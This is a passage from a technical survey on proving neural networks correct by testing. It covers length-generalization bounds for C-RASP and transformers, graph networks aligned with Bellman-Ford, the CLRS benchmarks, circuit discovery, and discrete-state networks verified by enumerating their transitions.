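In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) studied which classes of models have a usable bound. If a class has finitely many models of each size, a bound always exists, because each pair of models that differ has a shortest string on which they differ, and the longest of these strings sets the bound. But Chen, Ma and Li proved that a computable bound exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether any two given models in the class are equivalent.

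If the bound is computable, an algorithm can decide whether two models are equivalent by running both on every input up to that length. Conversely, an algorithm that decides equivalence can be used to compute the bound for models of a given size. It goes through all pairs of that size, discards the equivalent ones, and searches for the shortest input on which each remaining pair differs. Each search ends because such an input exists, and the longest of these inputs gives the bound. Context-free grammars, which describe the languages that need a stack, have no computable bound because no algorithm decides their equivalence. Learned controllers with unbounded memory have a similar problem.

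Chen, Ma and Li also found bounds for two restricted kinds of C-RASP program. The one-layer kind accepts a binary string of length n if

a · (number of 1s) − b · n − d > 0,

where a, b and d are whole numbers between −T and T, and a is positive. Strings up to a length on the order of T² are enough to tell any two such programs apart. For example, a majority vote uses a = 2, b = 1 and d = 0, while a rule that requires more than 51% of the symbols to be 1s uses a = 100, b = 51 and d = 0. The two rules agree on every string of up to 50 symbols and first differ at length 51, on strings with 26 ones.

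In the two-layer kind, the first layer has K tests, each comparing the share of 1s so far with a fixed threshold. The second layer counts how often each test succeeded and compares a weighted sum of these counts with a multiple of the string's length. The bound is then roughly T raised to a multiple of K.

### Why general C-RASP has no computable bound

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that C-RASP as a whole has no computable bound on the test length needed, even for two-layer programs. A two-layer program can count the positions where a comparison of earlier counts was true, as the balanced-bracket program does.

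The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for an algorithm to decide whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. Mathematicians have proved that no such algorithm exists. Yang and colleagues showed how to turn any such equation into a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string if the equation has a solution and none otherwise:

1. Break the equation into small equations of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z.
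2. For each small equation, write a program that accepts only strings in which the numbers of x's, y's and z's satisfy it.
3. Join the strings for all the small equations with a separator, and check that each variable has the same count wherever it appears.

Addition only requires comparing counts at the end of the string. Multiplication is harder because C-RASP cannot multiply two counts. The solution is to represent a product by repeated blocks. This string represents 2 · 3 = 6, with spaces added for readability:

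`xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY`

It contains two x's, three y's and six z's. The capital letters are extra symbols that do not count toward the variables. Every block must contain as many z's as there are x's in the whole string, but the program cannot reset its count of z's between blocks, so it checks at every y that the z's so far outnumber the Z's by the number of x's, and at every Y that their counts are equal.

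We can compare the finished program with one that rejects everything. If a computable bound existed, running the finished program on all strings up to that length would show whether it accepts anything, and therefore whether the equation has a solution. No algorithm can decide that, so no computable bound exists.

The required length must therefore grow faster than any computable function of program size. The same is true for two-layer transformers that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention, because they compute exactly what C-RASP programs compute. But the theorem is about the whole class, and particular programs can still be easy to verify. For example, the proof that the seven-line bracket program is correct does not depend on any bound on the required length.

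The result is consistent with the earlier two-layer bound, because those restricted programs lack constant terms, such as the 4 in "the number of a's minus the number of b's is at most 4". Yang and colleagues proved that without such terms, the programs cannot recognize balanced brackets with a fixed limit on nesting.

Another way to obtain a bound is to accept a small error. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) studies idealized transformers with one or two layers. If two such transformers differ by at most ε on all inputs up to a certain length, they differ by at most a constant multiple of ε on every input. For one layer, the proof replaces a long input with a short one in which the symbols that receive attention appear in nearly the same proportions. Above a minimum set by the numerical precision, the required length in this bound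 grows like 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples the length.

### Transformers that also round inside attention

Real computers store every number with limited precision. If a transformer also rounds numbers inside attention, very small weights become zero, so it cannot spread its attention evenly over an unlimited number of positions. Yang and colleagues showed that these fixed-precision transformers are equivalent to the positive fragment of C-RASP. Programs in this fragment can add counts and compare the total with a constant, but they cannot subtract one count from another, so they can check whether a string has at least 100 a's but not whether it has more a's than b's.

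This class has a computable bound exponential in the size of the program. The proof rewrites "at least c a's" as a chain of about c statements that an a occurred earlier. If any string satisfies a formula made of such statements, some string of polynomial length does. The chain is exponentially longer than c written in binary, which makes the bound exponential. To compare two programs, one applies this result to a third program that accepts exactly the strings on which they disagree.

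No general bound for this class can grow more slowly than exponentially. Suppose a is the only symbol. A program that accepts only the string of 1,000,000 a's needs just 20 binary digits for its constant. On every shorter string, it gives the same answer as a program that rejects everything.

### Why a few long strings can replace many short ones

The number of strings up to an exponential length is doubly exponential. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, from September 2026, reduces the number needed to exponential for the positive fragment and for one-layer C-RASP. The proof shows that if two programs differ, they differ on some string with a short description that uses repeat counts, such as "a repeated 1,000,000 times, then b". It is therefore enough to train on the strings with short descriptions, although some are very long.

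This may explain why the paper's transformers generalized on counting but not on its variant of parity, in which a string can contain at most 2k a's. Both tasks have C-RASP programs, but the parity program lists every allowed even number, so its size grows in proportion to k and the bound on the number of training strings is exponential in k. The counting task, which checks for more than k a's, needs a program of size only about log k, which gives a polynomial bound. However, these are upper bounds, and nobody has shown that the limited parity task needs exponentially many strings.

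*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) calculates how the number of training strings trades off against their length for fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings. A finite-state machine can track whether two such transformers have disagreed so far, and it never returns to a state it has left. If it can change state at most C times, every state it can reach is reachable within C symbols. Two transformers that agree on all strings up to length C therefore agree on strings of every length.

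Most random strings of length C do not take the machine through all its changes, so they reveal little about longer inputs. In an alphabet of s symbols, each random symbol has at least a 1/s chance of causing the next change, as long as one remains. Let P(K) be the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials, each with a 1/s chance of success. After training on N random strings of length up to K, the error rate on longer random strings is, with high probability, at most

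A / (N · P(K)),

where A depends on the sizes of the models and the confidence required. With two symbols and C = 20, P(20) is about one in a million, while P(40) is 0.56. Doubling the length thus reduces the number of strings that the theorem requires by a factor of more than 500,000. Beyond this point, longer strings help little, because P(K) cannot exceed 1.

This bound limits the share of random strings that the network gets wrong. The network could still fail on rare inputs, such as sums with a very long carry, so the bound does not prove that the network is correct on every input.

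### What the bounds imply for gradient descent

The training results assume idealized learners. Chen, Ma and Li's learner picks the simplest model that fits every string up to a given length, which is not practical in general. Even finding the smallest finite-state machine that fits the data is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. One of the learners Henry and colleagues analyzed draws random weights until a network fits all the training data.

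Yang and colleagues argue that if learning is hard even when the learner sees every short string and fits them all perfectly, learning by gradient descent on a sample should be harder still. This is true in the worst case, since no learner can reliably choose between two programs that agree on all its data. But on ordinary tasks, a learner whose inductive bias favors the right program can succeed much earlier, like the transformers that generalized from 50 symbols to 150.

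Experiments with gradient descent point in the same direction as the theory. Henry and colleagues trained transformers on three families of tasks, such as checking whether every letter of an alphabet has appeared, and tested them on strings up to five times as long as those in training. When the training strings were longer, far fewer of them were needed, although the analysis included only runs with perfect training accuracy. When Izzo and colleagues trained small transformers, the error leveled off as test inputs grew longer, and at a lower level when the training inputs were longer. Neither theory yet gives realistic training lengths for a particular model.

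The m + n − 2 bound compares two finished machines, so verification does not depend on how the weights were found. A network that has at most three states and passes the 15 tests computes parity, even if someone set its weights by hand. Choosing a narrower class of models can let a designer prove correctness by testing, but models in that class may be unable to do some useful tasks.

| Class of models | Test length that proves agreement | A task outside the class |
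|---|---|---|
| Finite-state machines with at most c states | 2c − 2 | Balanced brackets |
| Restricted one-layer C-RASP with constants up to T | On the order of T² | Checking whether the first symbol is 1 |
| Restricted two-layer C-RASP with K first-layer tests | Roughly T to a multiple of K | Balanced brackets with limited nesting |
| Fixed-precision transformers | Exponential in the model's size | Majority voting |
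| C-RASP with two or more layers | No computable bound | Parity |

Even a modest length bound can leave too many strings to test. A recurrent network with a 10-bit hidden state has at most 1,024 states. The bound for comparing it with the two-state parity machine is length 1,024, and there are 2^1025 − 1 binary strings up to that length. But a program that can read and set the hidden state needs to compute only 2,048 transitions, and a standard algorithm can then compare the resulting machine with the parity machine.

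## Graph neural networks that are built like the algorithm they learn

If a class of models is narrow enough, a finite set of tests can prove that a network in that class is correct. A similar result for shortest paths applies to graph neural networks whose layers have the same form as the steps of a known algorithm. The finite check in this case is the training loss on a few small graphs.

### Algorithmic alignment

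Researchers call this match algorithmic alignment. The survey *Combinatorial optimization and reasoning with graph neural networks* (2021) informally describes a network as aligned with an algorithm if the algorithm splits into parts that the network's modules can easily model.

*What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea to explain why, on many tasks, plain feedforward networks do much worse than graph networks on new inputs. A plain feedforward network, which passes its whole input through layers of weighted sums, can represent any function that a graph network can, so the two must differ in how easily they learn the function.

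Suppose a network has n modules, and it would compute the target exactly if they computed the functions f₁, …, fₙ. Let C(f_i) be the number of examples module i needs to learn f_i to a given accuracy with a given probability. The network aligns with the algorithm at level M if

n · max C(f_i) ≤ M,

so a smaller M means better alignment. A graph network applies one small module to every pair of connected nodes and then combines the results, so the module only has to learn a single step. A feedforward network has to learn the entire loop over the nodes, which takes far more examples.

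Xu and colleagues proved that about M examples are enough to learn the task, but under strong assumptions. The theorem assumes that the modules learn one after another and that each receives the correct intermediate values as labels, whereas ordinary training usually supplies only final answers. It applies only to new inputs from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not cover graphs larger than those in training.

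Their experiments agreed with the theory. One task was to find the difference between the highest and lowest values in a set of treasures. A feedforward network scored 9%, while Deep Sets, an architecture that processes each object separately and adds up the results, scored 96%. When the researchers sorted the treasures by value first, the feedforward network got a perfect score, because it only had to subtract one number from another. Another task was to find the two treasures furthest apart, which requires comparing pairs. Deep Sets scored 21% on this task, and graph networks scored over 90%.

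On a game based on shortest paths, only graph networks with at least four rounds of message passing did well. The standard algorithm needs seven rounds, but networks with four reached 94% accuracy, compared with 95% for networks with seven. Xu and colleagues explain that four rounds match a faster version of the algorithm, so good alignment and high accuracy do not show which version a trained network uses.

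### One step of Bellman-Ford and one network layer

The standard algorithm here is Bellman-Ford, which finds the distance from a source node to every other node. It starts with 0 at the source and a very large number β everywhere else. At each step, every node v updates its distance to

d_v = min (d_u + w_uv),

where the minimum is over v's neighbors u and v itself, w_uv is the length of the edge between u and v, and w_vv = 0. After K steps, d_v is the length of the shortest path from the source that uses at most K edges.

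A message-passing layer can have almost the same form:

h_v = f_up( min f_agg(h_u, w_uv), h_v ).

Here f_agg and f_up are small feedforward networks with trained weights. If f_agg adds its two inputs and f_up returns its first input, the layer carries out exactly one step of Bellman-Ford.

Take three nodes, s, a and b, with s as the source. The edge between s and a has length 2, the one between a and b has length 3, and the one between s and b has length 7. Let β be 100.

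| Node | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | min(0 + 0, 100 + 2, 100 + 7) = 0 | min(0 + 0, 2 + 2, 7 + 7) = 0 |
| a | 100 | min(0 + 2, 100 + 0, 100 + 3) = 2 | min(0 + 2, 2 + 0, 7 + 3) = 2 |
| b | 100 | min(0 + 7, 100 + 3, 100 + 0) = 7 | min(0 + 7, 2 + 3, 7 + 0) = 5 |

In the first step, b's distance is set to the length of the direct edge from s. In the second, it drops to the length of the shorter route through a. The architecture already supplies the loop over neighbors and the minimum, so the network only has to learn the addition. But it could still learn a function that matches addition on the training graphs but not on others.

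### When a low training loss is a certificate

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, proved that a suitable training loss rules this out. Their simplest case is a single layer with five parameters, p, q, r, b and c:

h_v = σ( r · min σ(p·h_u + q·w_uv + b) + c ).

The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Many choices of p, q, r, b and c make the layer carry out a Bellman-Ford step. For example, with p = q = 2, r = 1/2 and b = c = 0, the layer doubles every sum and then halves the smallest result. In general, rp and rq must equal 1, and rb + c must equal 0.

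Eight training graphs, each a path of one or two edges, are enough to enforce these conditions. If the error at every node of these graphs is below ε/20, the layer's output on any allowed graph lies between (1 − ε)d − ε and (1 + ε)d + ε, where d is the correct value. On each training graph, the formula reduces to one of four linear functions, depending on where σ outputs zero. The eight graphs cover all four cases and nearly determine the relevant products.

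A larger network could have thousands of weights whose effects cancel on the training graphs but not on others. The main theorem therefore adds a penalty for every non-zero weight, known as an L0 penalty:

loss = average error + η · (number of non-zero weights).

The network has L layers and learns K steps of Bellman-Ford, where L is at least K. Each f_agg and f_up has m layers of its own. The average is over the M nodes in the training set that have a finite distance. Most training graphs are paths of K + 1 edges, at most two of which have nonzero length. The others are a one-edge path, a two-edge path and a small graph that requires K separate additions.

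The proof shows that a network with nearly the lowest possible loss has no room for anything but Bellman-Ford:

1. Someone can set the weights by hand so that the network carries out K steps exactly with mL + mK + K non-zero weights. Its error is zero, so its loss is η(mL + mK + K).
2. No accurate network has fewer. To get the one-edge path right, each of the L update networks needs a non-zero weight in each of its m layers, or no information gets through. That accounts for mL weights. The graph with K additions requires K aggregation networks that use both a node's value and an edge length. Each needs a weight in every layer and a second one in its first layer, for another mK + K.
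3. The lowest possible loss is therefore η(mL + mK + K). The theorem requires η to be less than 1/(2M(mL + mK + K)), which keeps the total penalty below 1/(2M). An error of 1/2 at a single node would add that much to the average, so leaving out a necessary weight never pays.
4. Suppose a network's loss is within ε of the minimum, with ε smaller than η. It cannot have even one extra non-zero weight, because that would add η. The excess must all be prediction error, so the errors at the M training nodes add up to at most Mε.
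5. With so few weights, the network reduces to K updates of the form h_v = μ_k · min (h_u + ν_k · w_uv), each with just two numbers, μ_k and ν_k. The training paths have long edges in different places, so a wrong value would produce a visible error on at least one of them.

Each output is then between 1 − Mε and 1 + Mε times the correct K-step distance, on every allowed graph of any size. A two-layer network that learns two steps with two-layer modules has 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 non-zero weights.

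The training loss therefore works as a certificate, which a person can check by counting the non-zero weights, running the network on the training graphs and comparing the loss with a minimum known in advance.

The theorem assumes that the network takes a minimum over neighbors, that the input marks the source, and that edge lengths are non-negative and add up to less than β. It covers only K steps, so finding longer paths requires running the network repeatedly. It does not show that gradient descent will reach a low enough loss. The designers also had to know Bellman-Ford to choose the architecture and the training graphs.

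Gradient descent cannot minimize this loss directly. Reducing a weight from 0.5 to 0.4 does not change the number of non-zero weights, so the penalty's gradient there is zero. Nerem and colleagues instead trained with an L1 penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values, and then calculated the original loss. They report that it was low enough for the theorem to apply.

Their network had two layers, with 64 hidden units in each module, and learned two steps of Bellman-Ford. They added eight more small paths to the training set because this made training easier. On 200 test graphs with up to 200 nodes, the relative error was 0.006 with the L1 penalty and 0.288 without it. They also tested both networks on larger, sparse random graphs, running each once for two steps or three times in a row for six.

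| Steps and training | Error at 100 nodes | Error at 500 nodes | Error at 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, L1 penalty | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |
| Two steps, no penalty | 0.0202 | 0.0242 | 0.0183 |
| Six steps, L1 penalty | 0.0022 | 0.0029 | 0.0041 |
| Six steps, no penalty | 0.0617 | 0.0881 | 0.0951 |

Even without the penalty, the two-step error did not grow with graph size, which suggests that the architecture accounts for much of the size generalization. The penalty mattered most when the network ran repeatedly. Without it, the error at six steps was three to five times the error at two.

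### Which other algorithms this covers

*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach beyond Bellman-Ford. Its general theorem replaces the count of weights with a limit on how quickly a network's output can change with its input. The theorem requires a measure of distance between inputs under which a finite set of training examples can come close to every possible input, including graphs of any size.

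The correct answer for any graph is close to the correct answer for the nearest training example, because the target algorithm's output changes slowly. The network's answers for the two graphs are also close, because the training penalty limits how quickly they can change. So if the network is accurate on the training example, it must be nearly right on the other graph.

The theorem applies to message passing that takes a minimum, maximum or average over neighbors. It covers shortest paths with a fixed number of steps, a version of the PageRank algorithm for ranking web pages, and some problems that dynamic programming solves by combining answers to smaller problems. In general, however, it only proves that a suitable training set exists, and finding one may take a lot of computation.

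For Bellman-Ford, Wittig and colleagues give an explicit training set of only K + 1 paths and use a weighted L1 penalty that gradient descent can minimize directly. If the loss is within ε of its minimum, with ε below 1/2, the error on a distance d is at most ε(d + 1). But the network must have exactly K layers and pass a single number through each aggregation step. The penalty's strength and the edge lengths in the training set also grow exponentially with K.

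In their experiments, the average error was about 0.003 at every tested graph size from 64 to 1,024 nodes. An ordinary L1 penalty gave errors of 0.005 to 0.006. Like Nerem and colleagues, they do not prove that gradient descent finds the required solution.

They also proved that standard message passing cannot do some tasks, such as finding distances from a source that the input does not mark. In a ring of six nodes with equal edge lengths, every node receives the same messages at every step, so the network must give all six the same answer, even though their distances from the source range from 0 to 3.

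Another is finding the weight of a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the smallest total weight that connects all the nodes. For example, two graphs can each have six nodes, with two edges of weight 1 and one edge of weight 10 at every node. In the first graph, the weight-1 edges form a ring, and each weight-10 edge joins two opposite nodes. Five weight-1 edges connect all the nodes, so the tree's weight is 5. In the second, the weight-1 edges form two separate triangles, and the weight-10 edges run between them. Connecting all the nodes takes four weight-1 edges and one weight-10 edge, so the tree's weight is 14. A standard message-passing network gives the same answer for both graphs because every node receives the same messages.

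Marking one node lets a graph neural network compute shortest paths, but computing spanning trees requires a more powerful architecture. A network that adds up messages can count a node's neighbors exactly, but the general theorem does not cover this task because the count has no upper limit. It therefore remains open whether training on a finite set of graphs can guarantee the right answer.

### Benchmarks and hints

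Most research on learned graph algorithms measures accuracy on test graphs instead of proving guarantees. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard benchmark, CLRS-30. It covers 30 algorithms from a textbook by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, including algorithms for sorting, searching, string matching and geometry as well as graph problems.

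The benchmark represents every task as a graph. In sorting, for example, each item in the list is a node. The benchmark leaves out tasks with numerical answers, because scores might depend on how a network represents numbers. For shortest paths, a network therefore outputs the previous node on each path instead of the distance. Models are usually trained on inputs of up to 16 items and tested on inputs of 64.

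CLRS-30 also supplies hints, which record the algorithm's intermediate state after every step. In breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward from a source one edge at a time, a hint can be the set of nodes reached so far. Veličković and colleagues considered hints fundamental to progress. Hints are also attractive for verification because a network that reproduces every intermediate state of a known algorithm would seem to be following that algorithm.

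The best recent results mostly come from models trained without hints. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) reached an average accuracy of 96.64%. Its network stores information about every pair of nodes and updates the pair (i, k) by combining (i, j) and (j, k) for every possible j. This follows the Floyd-Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes. Removing hints improved results on most tasks, and models trained without them generally did better on inputs of up to 256 items.

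In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) raised the average to 97.20% with a single network that learned all 30 tasks from final answers alone. Using different versions of the design for different tasks gave 97.98%, although Mohsenvand chose some of those versions after seeing results.

Inputs of 64 items are still small. *SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of six graph algorithms with the same small training graphs but test graphs of up to 1,600 nodes. The test graphs include random graphs similar to the training data and Delaunay graphs, which are flat and map-like and have much longer paths. On breadth-first search, the best baseline labeled 99.2% of nodes correctly on the largest random graphs but only 55.6% on the largest Delaunay graphs. Hints helped on some tasks but not others.

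Accuracy per node can also hide failures. Minder and colleagues found that models with almost perfect node accuracy on breadth-first search still made at least one mistake on nearly every large graph. If a model is right on 99% of nodes and its errors are independent, it gets every node right on about one in ten million graphs of 1,600 nodes.

A network can reproduce every hint in training without having learned the algorithm. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) trained a graph network on breadth-first search 23 times from different random starting weights, and tested the resulting networks on long chains of tightly connected groups of nodes. Six failed on the longest chains, although they had matched every hint on all 6,000 training graphs. One made no errors for 15 steps, began marking nodes as reached too early at step 16, and had marked the entire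 graph by step 17.

This error could not show up on the training graphs because 99% of them were at most five steps deep. The researchers traced it to two things that breadth-first search does not need. One was the hidden state that the network carried from step to step alongside the list of reached nodes. Resetting this state every four steps repaired five of the six networks. The other was an input giving each node's number of neighbors. Holding this input at a typical value removed every failure. Some of the benchmark's own models, which have no such input, also began marking nodes too early after a certain number of steps.

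A layer that can express the right step may therefore also be able to express a wrong one. The sparsity penalty in Nerem and colleagues' theorem addresses this problem, because near the minimum loss it leaves no weights for anything that Bellman-Ford does not use.

Mohsenvand found a similar weakness in networks trained on Bellman-Ford without hints. On a map of 250 towns, where the farthest was 63 roads from the source, three networks that carried real numbers from step to step found the correct previous town for 58, 27 and 137 towns. Three versions that rebuilt their state from yes-or-no values at each step each found it for all 250. But those versions also had the addition and minimum for path lengths built in, so they had less to learn. Other researchers have built graph networks whose states are entirely discrete.

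Correct final answers are even weaker evidence. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi report that Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) could often read the fully sorted list from the internal states of the CLRS-30 baseline for insertion sort before the textbook algorithm would have finished. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) concludes that a correct result does not necessarily mean the network executed the algorithm faithfully. On one task, FloydNet's internal states matched the textbook algorithm's intermediate results, but Yu and colleagues do not treat this as proof that FloydNet runs the algorithm.

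### Finding Bellman-Ford inside a trained network

Researchers can also look for the algorithm in the weights. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that searches a graph network for a circuit, a small set of connections responsible for a particular behavior. The researchers tested it on a two-layer network with 18,240 connections between its units, trained on two steps of Bellman-Ford with Nerem and colleagues' setup.

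The method runs the network on a normal graph and on a corrupted copy. For Bellman-Ford, the copy had all edge lengths set to zero and the starting values of the source and the other nodes swapped. The method then estimates how much each connection in the network contributes to the difference between the two outputs, and averages these estimates over nodes and graphs. Starting from the highest-scoring connections, it builds complete paths from input to output, so the resulting circuit can run as a network by itself.

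The circuit it found had 10 weights, the number the theorem gives for a network of this shape. On test graphs, the circuit alone had an error of 0.0545, slightly below the full network's 0.0578. Removing the circuit from the network raised the error to more than 21,000. The circuit was therefore sufficient and necessary for the network's performance on those graphs.

Ranking connections by the size of their weights was enough to find the same circuit. This suggests that the L1 penalty had made the circuit much easier to find during training, by shrinking the weights that Bellman-Ford does not need.

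The full network did well on the test graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but the final 10 weights did not work alone until about 3,000. In between, the method found a larger circuit that gradually lost connections. In another setup, the smallest circuit appeared only after about 18,000 passes. If training had stopped when test accuracy leveled off, the network would have performed well, but its algorithm would have been harder to recognize.

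He and colleagues then trained a network on two tasks at once: finding distances and deciding which nodes are reachable from the source within two steps. It received separate inputs for the two tasks and classified every test node correctly on reachability. But the circuit had just 11 of the network's 18,432 connections and was almost identical to the one for Bellman-Ford. The network calculated reachability from its internal value for the distance, z, using the formula

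score = 2.6463 − 0.2927 · z.

A positive score means "reachable", so the network labels a node reachable when z is below about 9. This works on the test graphs because unreachable nodes keep their starting value of 1,000. But reachability does not depend on edge length. If z keeps growing with distance, the network will wrongly label a reachable node as unreachable when the edges leading to it are long enough. This shortcut is visible in the formula, although the test set did not reveal it.

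Circuits are harder to interpret in a network that learns more tasks and is less sparse. He and colleagues trained one network on seven graph algorithms from the two benchmarks, with test accuracy ranging from 36% on depth-first search to 98% on breadth-first search. Circuits with a small fraction of its 99,712 connections reproduced much of its behavior on individual tasks. Related algorithms, such as the three that use edge lengths, shared many connections. These circuits identify which connections the network uses for each task, but they are still far from an update rule that someone could check against a specification.

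## Forcing a network to compute with a few discrete states

A designer can give a network only a few internal states, so that its update rule is a finite table. This avoids much of the work of figuring out what rule a circuit in a trained network follows. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) built a graph network of this kind and trained it on six graph algorithms. They checked the learned transitions by hand, which let them guarantee that the network follows each algorithm on graphs of any size.

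A textbook algorithm's definition covers every possible transition, so a large input cannot lead it to a state that the definition doesn't cover. An ordinary graph network stores real numbers at each node, and on a larger graph these numbers can fall outside the range covered in training. To prevent this, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova added three constraints to an attention-based graph network.

### The three constraints

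First, every node and edge must be in one state from a fixed list. After each step, the network converts the numbers at each node or edge into one score per state and keeps only the state with the highest score. In the breadth-first search example in Yandex Research's *Discrete neural algorithmic reasoning*, a node is either Discovered or NotDiscovered. An edge is either a Pointer, which leads from a node to its parent in the search, or NotAPointer.

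Second, the network uses hard attention. Each node scores its incoming edges and takes a message only from the sender with the highest score. With softmax attention, the message would be a weighted average, and the weights would change as the graph grew. Suppose a node has one discovered neighbor, whose score is 5 higher than the score of every other neighbor. Softmax gives the discovered neighbor 91% of the weight when there are 16 neighbors, but only 8.5% when there are 1,600. Hard attention picks the discovered neighbor in both cases.

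Third, edge lengths and node numbers stay in a separate channel, because a finite set of states cannot store unlimited values. These numbers can affect the states only by breaking ties. When several edges into a node have equally important states, the node takes its message from the edge with the smallest number, or the largest if the algorithm requires it. The network adds a yes-or-no mark to that edge, which raises its attention score.

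Some algorithms, such as Bellman-Ford, also have to change the numbers. The discrete network decides only whether to keep a number, push it to a neighboring node or edge, or increase it by one. For the number s_ij on the edge from node i to node j, the update is

new s_ij = inc(e_ij) + keep(e_ij) · s_ij + push(x_i) · s_i.

Here e_ij is the edge's state, x_i is the node's state, s_i is the node's number, and inc, keep and push are each 0 or 1. If node i is at distance 2 from the source and the edge has length 3, setting keep and push to 1 and inc to 0 puts 5 on the edge. A similar formula moves the 5 to node j. Addition is built in, so the network only has to learn when to use it, whereas Nerem and colleagues' network had to learn addition itself.

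### How annealing makes discrete choices trainable

Gradient descent cannot directly train a network to choose the option with the highest score, because a small change to the weights usually leaves the choice unchanged. It cannot reduce a count of non-zero weights for the same reason. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova therefore replaced each discrete choice during training with a softmax of the scores divided by a number called the temperature. As the temperature falls, the softmax shifts from spreading its weight over all the options to concentrating it on the best one. They lowered the temperature at every training step, from 3.0 to 0.01, which is called annealing.

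Suppose two options have scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 3.0, the better option gets 58% of the weight, so both still influence the result and training can adjust both. Halfway through training, when the temperature is about 0.17, the better option gets 99.7%, and at 0.01 it gets almost all of the weight. The method, Gumbel-Softmax, also adds random noise to the scores during training, so the lower-scoring option sometimes gets more weight. The finished network always picks the option with the highest score.

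Training also used hints. At every step of training, the network received the correct current states and learned to predict the next ones, a method known as teacher forcing. With continuous states, this can hide small errors that build up once the network runs on its own predictions. When a discrete network predicts the right state, it reproduces that state exactly, so there is no small error to carry forward.

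### One step of breadth-first search

Take five nodes joined by the edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–4, 3–4 and 4–5, with node 1 as the source. After one step, nodes 1, 2 and 3 are Discovered. In the second step, all nodes update at the same time, and nodes 4 and 5 do so as follows:

1. Node 4 scores the edges from nodes 2, 3 and 5 and an edge from itself, which every node has. Discovered senders score higher, so nodes 2 and 3 are tied for first place.
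2. Node 2 has the smaller number, so its edge gets the mark and wins.
3. Node 4 receives the message that a Discovered node sends. A small feedforward network combines this message with node 4's current state and outputs the new state, Discovered.
4. The edge from node 4 to node 2 becomes a Pointer. An edge's update depends on its own state and on the messages that its two ends took along it.
5. Node 5 can receive a message only from node 4 or itself. Both are still NotDiscovered, so node 5 does not change until the next step.

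### Proof by enumerating the transitions

In this example, a node's next state depends only on its current state and one message, so with two states and two possible messages there are four cases.

| Current state | State of the sender | Correct next state |
|---|---|---|
| NotDiscovered | NotDiscovered | NotDiscovered |
| NotDiscovered | Discovered | Discovered |
| Discovered | NotDiscovered | Discovered |
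| Discovered | Discovered | Discovered |

An edge has at most 18 cases, because it has two states and can carry either of two messages, or none, in each direction. A person or program can run the trained feedforward networks on every case and compare the results with the algorithm's. The full model has an extra node connected to all the others, which adds cases, but the total does not depend on the size of the graph.

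Attention must be checked separately because it determines which message a node receives. For breadth-first search, the check must show that an undiscovered node always gives a discovered neighbor a higher score than an undiscovered one. It must also show that the mark raises an edge's score for every pair of states, but never enough to put an undiscovered neighbor above a discovered one. The mark must go to the best edge among those with equally important states. Otherwise, it could go to an undiscovered neighbor with the lowest number and leave two discovered neighbors tied.

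The network starts in the same states as breadth-first search, so by induction, as in the parity proof, it follows the algorithm on every graph. Textbooks already contain proofs that breadth-first search is correct.

This proves that the network follows its description, which is very hard to prove for a network with continuous states. But recognizing the algorithm took little work because the hints had given every state a meaning before training began. The guarantee also depends on the number of steps, which the network does not learn and the experimenters set to the length of the algorithm's own run. The computer's arithmetic must also be accurate enough that rounding never changes which number is smallest.

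### Results on graphs 100 times larger

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes from the SALSA-CLRS benchmark and tested on graphs of up to 1,600. Training on one task took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. The table compares the discrete network with a pointer graph network, the stronger of two baselines, at 1,600 nodes. Scores are percentages averaged over five runs.

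| Task | Baseline: nodes right | Baseline: whole graphs right | Discrete: whole graphs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 98.5 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Depth-first search | 23.1 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Shortest paths | 84.5 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Minimum spanning tree | 66.8 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Independent set | 98.9 | 5.2 | 100 |
| Eccentricity (greatest distance from a node) | one answer per graph | 83.0 | 100 |

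The discrete network also scored 100% at every smaller size. For breadth-first search, these scores would be fairly weak evidence without the proof, because the benchmark's random graphs stay shallow as they grow. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi found that in graphs of 16 to 800 nodes, the node farthest from the source is on average only 2.6 to 4.1 edges away. The enumeration also covers deep graphs.

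Without the discrete states, the same processor did no better than the baselines on any task, so the other two constraints were not enough. Testing discrete states without the separate channel would not have been useful, because representing edge lengths with a few states would lose information the algorithms need.

Removing the hidden state carried between steps is not enough either. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained a version of their breadth-first search network without it. That version was perfect on their deep test graphs but labeled only 69% of nodes correctly on random graphs of 800 nodes. It still read each node's number of neighbors as a real number, while versions that kept the hidden state but lacked this input scored 100% on the same random graphs. If the number of neighbors had been kept in the separate channel of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's design, it could only have broken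 ties.

### What the constraints cost

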